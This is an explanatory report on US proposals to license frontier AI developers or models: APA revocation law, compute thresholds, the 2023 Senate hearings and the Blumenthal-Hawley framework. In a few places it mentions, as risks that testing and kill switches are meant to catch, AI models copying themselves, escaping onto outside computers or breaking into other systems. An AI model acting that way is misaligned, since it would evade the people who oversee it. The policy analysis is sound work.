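# Proposals to license frontier AI models or developers in the United States

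## What a license is in American law and how to test a licensing proposal

In the American debate, licensing frontier AI means requiring a company to get the federal government's permission before it builds or releases one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Witnesses proposed the idea to a Senate committee in May 2023, and senators, House members and think tanks have since drafted versions of it. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of five governance proposals, uses the term "frontier models" for systems with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". A company releases, or deploys, such a model when it makes the model available outside the company, either through an online service that it runs itself or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of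 the weights can run the model.

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a license to release an AI model, so if a released model is later found to be dangerous, the government has no license to withdraw. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress could still require licenses, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear on December 1 what shape a congressional effort on AI would take. One way to test a licensing proposal is therefore to check whether its provisions for the time after release would let the government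 withdraw permission for a dangerous model.

### What counts as a license

Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) in 1946 to set common rules for how federal agencies make decisions. The Act defines a license broadly. According to the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the term covers an agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". A bill can therefore propose a license without using the word. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework of October 2026, for example, would require AI companies to obtain a federal "charter" and have it reapproved every ten years, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter from a federal agency is a license under the Act.

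How long the permission lasts matters more. Some approvals have no further effect once the holder has acted on them. Others must stay in force for the holder to continue the activity lawfully, and the agency can suspend them (stop them for a time, or until the holder meets some condition) or revoke them (end them). This continuing kind can be called a suspendable authorization. A proposal can require a license for release and still fail to create a suspendable authorization, if the license covers only the act of release and no clause gives the agency power over the model afterwards.

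### The default rule for taking a license away

The Administrative Procedure Act's rules on withdrawing a license are in 5 U.S.C. § 558. Before an agency opens proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements". The agency may skip both steps if the holder acted willfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Neither step amounts to a trial, and the Seventh Circuit held in 1982 that customs brokers had no right to a full adjudicatory hearing before the government suspended their special permits. The court also held that the government had satisfied the notice rule.

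These withdrawal rules apply by default, and under section 559 a later statute displaces them only if it does so expressly. If Congress passed an AI licensing law with no clause on withdrawal procedure, the requirements of written notice and a chance to comply would apply, along with their two exceptions.

The Administrative Procedure Act would not give an AI licensing agency the power to revoke licenses. Section 558 forbids an agency to impose any sanction except as authorized by law, and the Act counts suspending or revoking a license as a sanction. The safety exception excuses an agency from giving notice, but it does not authorize the revocation. That authority has to come from another law, and a licensing law that omits it invites a dispute over whether the agency has it.

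In *United States et al. v. Seatrain Lines, Inc* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission could revoke a shipping company's certificate, once final, only "as specifically authorized by Congress". Seatrain ran ships that could hoist loaded railroad cars aboard. In 1942 the Commission, which regulated carriers, gave it a certificate to carry "commodities generally" between New York, New Orleans and Texas City. The Commission reopened the case in 1944, then canceled the certificate and ordered a much narrower one in its place. It argued that the first certificate contained an obvious error, that the Commission had power to attach terms and conditions, and that the statute let it modify its own "orders". The Court rejected all three arguments. Congress had given the Commission express power to revoke trucking companies' certificates but no such power over water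 carriers' certificates. The Commission's own spokesman had told the Senate in 1940 that revocation was not essential for water carriers if the penalties were adequate.

*Seatrain* interprets one transport statute, and a court might read a broad grant of power in an AI law more generously. In *United States v. Rock Island Co.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Seatrain* and let the Commission add conditions to a certificate that had reserved the power to add them. But Seatrain's certificate had also been subject to conditions that the Commission might attach later, and the Commission still lost. A drafter who wants the government to be able to withdraw permission would be wise to state that power explicitly.

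Airline law provides an example of explicit authority to revoke a license. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it added a requirement that carriers stay fit to fly after certification, and the statute allowed the government to "modify, suspend, or revoke" the certificate of a carrier that did not. The Department of Transportation later wrote a rule that treated an airline dormant for more than a year as unfit. One such airline sued after the department revoked its certificates without a hearing. In *Air North America v. Department of Transportation* (1991), the Ninth Circuit upheld the revocation because the statute listed that remedy and a hearing had no purpose when nobody disputed the facts that were decisive under the rule.

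The decision is weaker on procedure than on the power to revoke. The Eleventh Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion about the hearing in 1989, and the Ninth Circuit relied on the *Chevron* doctrine of deference to agencies, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. But the statute itself contained both the power to revoke and the continuing duty of fitness, which the Department could enforce long after it had issued the certificate.

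An expiry date is a poor substitute for such a power. Under section 558, if the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the license stays in force until the agency makes a final decision, so a company with a ten-year license could keep operating past the tenth year.

### Registration, review, emergency orders and audits

AI bills also use several instruments that resemble licenses and give the government different powers.

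Registration ordinarily means a duty to file information. An agency can stop a company that fails to file, but not one whose paperwork is complete. The APA's definition of a license includes registration, which makes sense where an agency may refuse an applicant or remove a registrant, but much less sense where acceptance is automatic. Four senators separated registration from licensing in the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), archived by AGORA. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model and would need a license from it before release. The framework has no provision for revoking that license.

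Pre-deployment review is a government examination of a model before release. It lets an agency stop a release if the law also adds a power to prohibit or a standstill, which is a rule that forbids release while the review is pending. Executive Order 14409 calls for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners, but it does not make any release depend on the result.

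An emergency order lets an agency that finds a danger temporarily stop a model already in use, whether or not the model was licensed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The APA's rule on notice and a chance to comply does not apply to these powers, because they do not operate on a license. Its requirement of legal authority still applies, because the APA's definition of a sanction also includes a simple prohibition.

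The government has already had access to a model suspended without ever having licensed it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

An audit duty requires a developer to let an outside examiner check its work. It does not by itself let an agency stop the developer from doing anything, though the agency may be able to penalize a company that skips the audit. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included an audit duty. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the state attorney general sue. It would have regulated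 developers substantially without requiring them to ask for permission at any point.

### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

Every one of these instruments needs a rule about which models it covers. The most common starting point is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. A widely used rule of thumb for language models puts it at six operations for each parameter (each of the numbers in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

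training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens would come to about 2 × 10^26 operations.

The usual legal threshold, 10^26 operations, comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order used the threshold to decide who had to report and did not require anyone to get permission. Relying on the Defense Production Act, it told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies disclose their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. The threshold was a stopgap until the Secretary defined better technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20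 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are slower.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, but other drafters had already adopted its threshold of 10^26. The senators' 2024 framework used that threshold and also required that the model be broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

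A developer can calculate compute before training begins, so everyone knows in advance whom a rule covers. But compute measures the size of an effort, not the danger of the result, so a threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The lower threshold for biological data partly reflects this problem. Some later drafters have turned to other measures. The Kill Switch Act uses a training run that costs over $100 million in computing and at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year, while Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations.

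### Five questions and a test case

Narayanan and colleagues sort governance proposals by asking why to govern, what, who and how. They leave out *when*, because the proposals they studied rarely discussed the order in which different measures should come into play. For a license, timing is most of the matter, so the questions need a different cut:

1. What needs permission: training a model, releasing it, or operating as an AI company at all?
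2. Who grants the permission?
3. Does the permission continue after release, or is it spent on release day?
4. What triggers withdrawal?
5. What must then stop?

Problems are easiest to miss in the fourth question, which is about triggers. A trigger is the finding or event that a text requires before the government may suspend, revoke or block. Some triggers are violations, such as a false statement in an application or a missing safeguard. Others are dangers, regardless of who is at fault. A developer may pass every required test, receive its license and only then learn of a danger that the tests missed. If the law allows withdrawal only for violations, the agency has no ground to act, because the developer has complied.

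Answers to the fifth question range from narrow to broad. An order might stop sales to new customers but let existing customers keep access. A broader order might also cover the developer's internal use, further training, and other companies that host the model.

Applying each proposal to the same hypothetical case makes the answers comparable. A developer trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access through its own online service, without releasing the weights. Four months later, testers show that the model gives usable help with a biological weapon. There is no evidence that the developer lied or skipped a test.

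While Executive Order 14110 was in force, this developer would have exceeded its reporting threshold and would have had to report its training and its red-team results, including those on biological weapons. The order's reporting rules gave the Secretary no power to halt the service. If a statute required a license for release but provided nothing further, the agency could reasonably skip the written notice on grounds of public safety. The developer would then argue, citing *Seatrain*, that Congress never authorized revocation, and that it had met every condition of its license anyway. Both arguments would fail under a statute with a continuing safety condition and an express power to suspend, and the agency could order the developer to close the service that day. That shutdown order would work because every user reaches the model through the developer's servers.

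In a variant of the case, the developer has published the model's weights. The agency can order the developer to stop offering them, and may be able to bar cloud companies from hosting the model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The license for such a model may be legally revocable, but the agency can reliably keep the model from people who would misuse it only by refusing to allow publication in the first place.

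## The calls for a federal AI licensing agency in spring and summer 2023

Licensing AI and revoking those licenses both came up at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Altman and Marcus wanted a federal agency with power over AI models before and after release, while Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

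### Altman's proposal

In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, according to *Transcript*, a rush record of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023). In his written testimony, he referred more loosely to "licensing or registration requirements", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). The two differ greatly, since registration usually takes only paperwork. Under questioning, Altman favored licenses.

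Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a federal commission has to license it first. He wanted an agency for AI that issues a license "and can take it away", and thought companies would behave better if they could lose their business. Altman replied, "Clearly that should be part of what an agency can do."

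Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman first proposed a federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could later withdraw the license. Second, he proposed safety standards that would require a model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, including a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, he proposed independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would say whether the model met the standards.

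Kennedy followed up in writing to ask for the specific list of tests. Altman's June 22 reply in *Questions for the Record* (2023) described OpenAI's own process for deciding what to release. The company tested wholly new models more heavily than small changes to old ones, and a safety board reviewed the most novel models. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as a rate of refusals in some category of risk. At other times it asked whether its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. A company can use that sort of judgment for its own release decisions, but an agency would struggle to defend a suspension with it, because the developer could always answer that its own understanding had converged.

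The threshold for requiring a license was just as unsettled. When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a statute would define its scope, Altman said a threshold based on training compute would be easiest but would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write, and he left its contents "up to you all to decide". When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named a model that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and one that could help create novel biological agents.

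Sam Altman wanted licensing to apply to future AI models, not those already on sale. He told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that it was for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. In his June answers, he again limited licensing to "future generations" of the most capable models. He compared it with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that license holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. He did not say in those answers what could cause a developer to lose its license.

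### Marcus's recall power and Montgomery's rules for uses

Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drugs before companies may sell them. A developer would make a safety case, which argues with evidence that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. He cared most about the scale of a release, and suggested that a company might release a system to a million or ten million people and learn from what went wrong, but should not release it to a hundred million without external review.

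Marcus's proposed agency would also monitor products already in use, "with authority to call things back". He cited Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft had recently released, which advised a journalist to get a divorce. Companies had pulled earlier chatbots after problems, including Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, but Microsoft kept Sydney on the market. Marcus said he would have withdrawn it temporarily. A recall power would have let an agency make that decision for Microsoft. Bad marital advice is a much weaker reason for a recall than help with a weapon, but Marcus did not say what finding would justify one.

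Montgomery argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, which sets rules for deploying AI in particular uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess the system's effects, including bias, and show the results. She pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a similar approach. She saw no need for a new agency because existing regulators had authority in their own fields, and she did not want to delay action on present harms while Congress built one.

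That is a fair point about elections, credit or hiring, where some agency or law already applies, but it is much weaker against the danger in the test case. A rule about uses binds a lender or an employer that uses a model. It does little to constrain someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen, since that person would not file an impact assessment. Hirono made a similar objection at the hearing. She doubted that regulators could sort AI by use, because the same tool can write a joke or produce something like election fraud. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware added that the existing agencies lacked both money and statutory powers, and Montgomery agreed.

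She also softened her position on licensing. When Graham asked whether companies should need a license to produce these tools, she answered, "some of them potentially, yes". She later told Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could envision the need for a specialized agency.

### What the senators asked about the agency

The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing: Graham, Booker, Richard Durbin of Illinois and Peter Welch of Vermont. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission while in the House. He compared the moment to the founding of the Securities and Exchange Commission and of the commission that regulated railroads.

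Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee and had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, worried that such an agency might be unable to do its job. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. An agency that cannot test a model itself has to take the developer's or an auditor's word on whether the model has become so dangerous that it should be withdrawn from the market.

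Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up serving the companies they are supposed to control, and he expected the same of this one. He proposed instead to let people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he said that they can take a decade or more and that existing law leaves gaps. Relying on lawsuits would also probably leave the service in the test case running, because nobody has yet been hurt and so nobody has an injury to sue over.

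### The five questions applied to Altman's version

Altman was clear on two of the five questions. A new federal agency would grant the permission, and the permission would still apply after release, because the agency could take it away. He proposed, in outline, a suspendable authorization.

Exactly what would need a license is less clear. His opening statement covered development as well as release, so a developer would need a license before anyone knew what the model could do. To Kennedy he spoke of licensing an "effort", while Graham's remark about companies losing their business implies one license for the whole company. An agency could use its power to revoke licenses more readily if each model had its own, because it could stop one model and leave the rest running. Revoking a company-wide license would close every product, which an agency would hesitate to do over a single model.

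Altman came closest to naming grounds for withdrawing a license when he told Kennedy that the agency would "ensure compliance with safety standards", which suggests withdrawal for violations. He did not say whether a newly discovered danger would be enough if the developer had broken no rule, how much evidence the agency would need, whether an auditor's finding would bind it, or which activities would have to stop once a license was withdrawn.

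The test case also shows a problem with the capability threshold that Altman preferred. The developer's tests missed the model's ability to help with a biological weapon, so the model might not have needed a license when it was released. A compute threshold could have covered it from the start. When testers found the danger four months later, the model would cross the capability threshold and the developer would be operating without a license. A statute could order the service closed at once or give the developer time to apply, but Altman's proposal did not specify which. If the model already had a license, the agency would have to show that it no longer met the safety standards, even though the developer had passed every test.

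In the week of the hearing, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* said that the proposal "isn't ready for prime time". That was right at least about withdrawing licenses, because Altman had endorsed giving an agency that power without describing when it could be used.

### Microsoft's blueprint and *Frontier AI Regulation*

On May 25 Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The plan proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. The data center license would add a point of control that Altman's proposal lacked. If a developer ignored an order to close its service, the agency could go to the company that supplies the computers, whose license it would control. That power would also give the agency a firmer way to keep cloud companies from hosting a model whose weights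 are already public. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified at another Senate hearing in September (Miller 2023, *Transcript*).

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest argument that summer for regulating frontier models. It started from three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly beyond the reach of any safeguard. It concluded that regulation needs a process for setting safety standards, a way for the government to see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply.

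Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as one option for ensuring that developers comply with safety standards. They thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could identify and punish developers that broke the standards, or the government could license "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". Under supervision, a developer may release a model unless the authority intervenes, whereas under licensing it has to wait for approval. Anderljung and colleagues did not say that licensing was the better choice. They warned that overregulation could stifle innovation, but also that governments could move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

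Anderljung and colleagues addressed questions that Altman had left open. They defined frontier models by the dangerous capabilities the models could have, because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. As a first approximation, they suggested models trained with more than some very large amount of compute. Such a threshold does not depend on tests that might miss a dangerous capability. They conceded, however, that their definition was not precise enough for a regulation.

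Their safety standards also applied after release. If significant new information about a model's capabilities emerged, the developer should repeat its risk assessment and update its safeguards. A licensing law could make this a condition of the license, much as airline law requires carriers to stay fit to fly. In the test case, a developer that learned of the biological danger and did nothing would violate its license, giving the agency grounds to act. But a developer that promptly reassessed the model and added a weak filter might still comply. To stop that model, the law would also need to set a standard for the updated safeguards to meet.

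### The July hearing

Blumenthal had come to support an agency by the time his subcommittee met again on July 25. He listed "a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development" among the rules under discussion, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies had just made at the White House but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

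Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a danger close to the one in the test case. A six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had found that existing AI tools could fill in some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of them within two to three years. This was a company's extrapolation from its own study, but it gave the senators a concrete reason to want AI systems checked before release.

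In his opening statement, Amodei said that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, including tests by third parties and by national security experts in the government. He did not ask for licenses by name, but if an agency had to certify the results before release, that certificate would be a license under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition. He did not say who would certify the results, and he described no power over a model after release. Yet he conceded that testers cannot easily find all of a system's bad behaviors until a company has deployed it widely. If so, some dangers will get past the tests, and a law that covers only the release decision would not address them.

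Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, explicitly called for licenses. He proposed licensing "people and organizations", who would have standardized duties to evaluate and reduce harm and to allow independent audits. The framework would also restrict systems with unacceptable levels of risk. That restriction could apply to a dangerous model even if its developer had done nothing wrong, depending on who decides which risks are unacceptable.

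Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the most explicit statement about withdrawing models. He supported licensing and a national agency, and added two measures for models already in use. He wanted a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and he said that systems that break the rules "must be recalled from the market." His examples of broken rules ranged from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. He also rejected in advance the defense that such behavior is too hard to prevent.

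Russell's trigger depends on what the model does, so it would cover the test case even though the developer neither lied nor skipped a test. But it is too broad. At the May hearing, Marcus had described a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. Since all chatbots of the time made things up, a strict reading of Russell's rule could have removed all of them from the market. A looser reading would let an agency choose which defamatory chatbots to recall without a stated standard. A bill would have to treat the biological weapon case differently from the defamation case, with either different triggers or different remedies.

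### Entrenched incumbents and open models

When the largest companies in an industry ask for licensing, people reasonably suspect that they want to keep competitors out. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work* (2023) described a familiar tactic in which technology executives avoid openly opposing regulation and promote the version they prefer. Marcus told Welch that if only big companies can bear the burden of the rules, the rules "keep out the little players" and may achieve nothing else. Blumenthal gave a similar warning.

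Altman replied that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that startups and independent researchers should work under lighter rules. He also said that only a few companies could afford to train frontier models in any case. Booker asked whether that concentration was dangerous. Altman saw danger in it but also a benefit, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch.

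This answers the objection for companies that stay small, but less so for a company trying to catch up, which would need its first license at about the time it became a serious competitor. By then, the incumbents would know the agency and have lawyers to handle licensing. Altman's plan to license only future models would also have exempted OpenAI's existing products. None of this shows that he was insincere, and Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, vouched for the sincerity of his fears at the hearing. But by May 2025, Altman had returned to the Senate to warn against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

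The license could still be justified despite its harm to competition if the danger is large enough. That depends a good deal on the threshold, since a low one would harm competition the most. A high one would exempt smaller models, and Altman acknowledged to Welch that a smaller model can still cause great harm.

Altman said repeatedly that licensing should not slow open-source work, but he was talking about less capable models that would fall below the licensing threshold. An open model above the threshold would need a license. Because anyone can download an open model's weights, no agency could undo its release, and a cautious agency would have reason to refuse the license.

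Bengio accepted that consequence. He told the senators that training a large model cost around a hundred million dollars, but that once a company had published one, other people could cheaply adapt it to a harmful task. He admitted that he did not know how to fix this for the models already in circulation. He suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, which was feasible because very few companies could make them. Anderljung and colleagues also worried about models spreading beyond control. They counted open release as a form of broad deployment, so a deployment license would cover it.

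The promise to spare open source therefore applied only to models that the proponents considered safe enough to exempt. They meant to burden the most capable open models, and their argument for doing so depended on how likely those models were to be dangerous, which nobody could yet measure well in the summer of 2023.

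## The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of September 2023

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that held the May and July hearings, announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on September 8, 2023. The one-page framework lists what Congress should do but contains no statutory language. Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

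The first of the framework's five parts is licensing. The others cover liability for harm, export controls, disclosure, and protections for consumers and children. In May, Hawley had wanted lawsuits instead of an agency because he expected the companies to capture any agency that regulated them. The framework calls for both a licensing body, whose staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules, and a right to sue AI companies over harms.

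### Registering or licensing, companies or models

The five-sentence licensing paragraph in the text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's most capable model. To be licensed, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance (controls on the data a system uses) and adverse incident reporting. The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses.

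The paragraph's heading calls for a licensing regime, but its opening sentence only requires companies to register. The next sentence lists the registration of information about models among the "licensing requirements." The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) treats these as two steps, in which a company registers and then pursues a license. This is probably the best reading, since the four conditions would have little purpose if the oversight body could not refuse anyone a license.

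The paragraph is also unclear about whether the license belongs to a company or to a model. Companies register and undergo audits, but the information they register is about their models. Among supporters, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted strict rules for advanced AI, described licenses for models. Daniel Colson, who ran another policy group, praised licensing requirements "for training and deployment", according to The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*. The paragraph does not tie the license to training or deployment. It covers companies "developing" models and mentions deployment only to require testing beforehand.

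If the license covered the company, it might release new models without reapplying, as long as it kept its four programs running. Licensing each model separately would let the oversight body decide on every one.

### Conditions without a revocation clause

The framework does not mention suspending or revoking a license. However, it makes licensing conditional on developers "maintaining" their programs, which is most naturally read to mean that the conditions continue after a license is granted. On that reading, a developer that dismantled its testing team after getting a license would no longer meet them.

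The senators did not write that a company would lose its license for failing a condition, or that the oversight body could order anything to stop. Withdrawal is an inference about how a statute built on the framework would work, since failing a condition of a license is the obvious ground for taking it away. Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act would supply the procedure.

If Congress had enacted the paragraph word for word, a developer facing revocation could have cited *Seatrain*, the 1947 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let an agency revoke a certificate without express authority. The oversight body would have answered that a conditional license implies a power to enforce the conditions, but a similar argument had failed in that case. One sentence on revocation in a bill would have settled the matter. The lack of a revocation power in a one-page outline is weak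 evidence of what the senators wanted, especially as Blumenthal had heard Altman agree in May that an agency should be able to revoke licenses.

Nothing else in the framework clearly fills this gap. The audit power covers companies "seeking licenses" and doesn't mention those that already hold one. The liability part lets the oversight body take enforcement action, but only when a company's systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognized harm. The consumer part calls for "safety brakes", but its examples are telling people when AI is making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review.

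In the test case, the developer would need a license under any of these readings because it sells a large general-purpose model. When testers later discover the biological danger, the developer still has all four programs, so it has not obviously failed a condition. Because nobody has been hurt, the liability part does not yet apply, and the developer might not even have to report the finding, since the framework does not define an adverse incident.

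The oversight body's best argument would be that a developer that knows of the danger and leaves the model running is hardly maintaining a risk management program. The developer might defeat that argument by adding a weak new filter, even if the statute included a power to suspend. The same might happen under the standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

If a developer has published a model's weights, the framework's only tool is its export controls, which would limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. A broad export rule might stop a company from putting weights online, because people in those countries could download them, but it would not affect weights already published.

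### The hearing of September 12

Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee heard three witnesses: Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, whose chips many AI developers use; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step" in his written testimony, which Microsoft summarized in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

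Blumenthal asked what powers the oversight body would need. Smith replied that licensing was indispensable for the most advanced models and the riskiest applications, though it could not address every problem. He compared it to a driver's license, which a person needs before driving. He also wanted other agencies to learn to assess AI so that, for example, the Food and Drug Administration would keep control of drug approvals.

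Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the license would be to train a model, to sell access to it, or to buy and use it, which the framework had left open. "Who is the licensed entity?" he asked, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy. Developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends.

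Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the GPT model would need one before its maker could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration certifying that a Boeing plane is safe before Boeing can sell it to United Airlines. Under Smith's account, which is clearer than the framework, the developer would get a license for each model after training it, and customers could then build on that model. Smith also favored licenses for some high-risk uses.

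Blumenthal brought up the Boeing 737 MAX, a certified plane that the FAA grounded in 2019 after two fatal crashes, to point out that other countries had looked to the United States for the redesign and approval. The plane had passed its review and then turned out to be dangerous, which could also happen with a licensed AI model, but nobody at the hearing asked how the government would suspend or revoke an AI license.

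The witnesses spent more time on which models should need a license. Smith said that models like GPT-4, which might do 10,000 things well, were relatively easy to regulate because there were so few. He was more troubled by a cheap, open-source university model that did only four things well, if one of them could help create a new virus. Such a model might not count as general-purpose under the framework, in which case it would be covered only if its use counted as high-risk. Smith did not offer a definition that would solve this, but he wanted to avoid both a license that only a few big companies could get and one that people had to get for no good reason.

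Dally would have based the rules on how a model is used. A model that chooses a medical procedure can do far more harm than one that sets the temperature in a building, so AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing. He thought the government could effectively regulate the use and deployment of models but would struggle to regulate their creation, since developers could train them abroad and carry them on a USB drive. Nvidia had a commercial interest in light rules for the developers who buy its chips, but Dally was right that models are easy to copy and move. His approach, like IBM's proposal to regulate uses, would still do little about the danger in the test case.

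Hartzog called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that are necessary but give lawmakers the illusion that they have done enough. He said companies turn such procedures into box-checking exercises. He praised the framework for using many different tools and did not single out its licensing conditions. But as written, all four conditions require only that a company run a program. A developer must have a testing program, for example, but the framework does not say that the model must pass the tests. Hartzog's rule for dangerous systems was "if you can't make it safe, it shouldn't exist." A license with that rule as a continuing condition would have given the oversight body grounds to act in the test case.

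Senator John Kennedy doubted that the Senate was ready to legislate on this scale. He did not think it could yet write a bill "that looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected it to take baby steps.

### What CSET and the Center for AI Policy found missing

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was open to licensing. Its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. In its response to the framework, CSET argued that lawmakers first had to define the key elements of safety, responsibility and harm, because a licensing body cannot judge a company's efforts to prevent harm until it knows which harms count. It suggested starting with its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalog of cases in which AI systems have caused problems. This would help with familiar harms but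 would be less useful for a capability that testers have found and nobody has yet used.

The most detailed response was the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, published on October 24, 2023. The group supported the licensing regime but wanted a bill to set specific criteria for who needs a license. It proposed classifying a system as high-risk if it passed even one of a set of thresholds. The oversight body would adjust the thresholds as algorithms became more efficient. The group pointed to "effective compute", a measure that Anthropic used to account for such gains. It also proposed a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or demand forecasting.

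The group also suggested that the licensing body examine the model's technical safeguards, the security of its components, and its dangerous capabilities, including bioweapon design and the ability to replicate itself. This would partly meet Hartzog's objection, because the body would examine the model as well as the company's procedures. The group relied on lawsuits to address harm after release. Developers would pay for tangible damage above $100 million without proof of negligence. That gives developers a strong reason to shut down a dangerous model early, but leaves the decision to them. The group did not propose a power to suspend or revoke a license.

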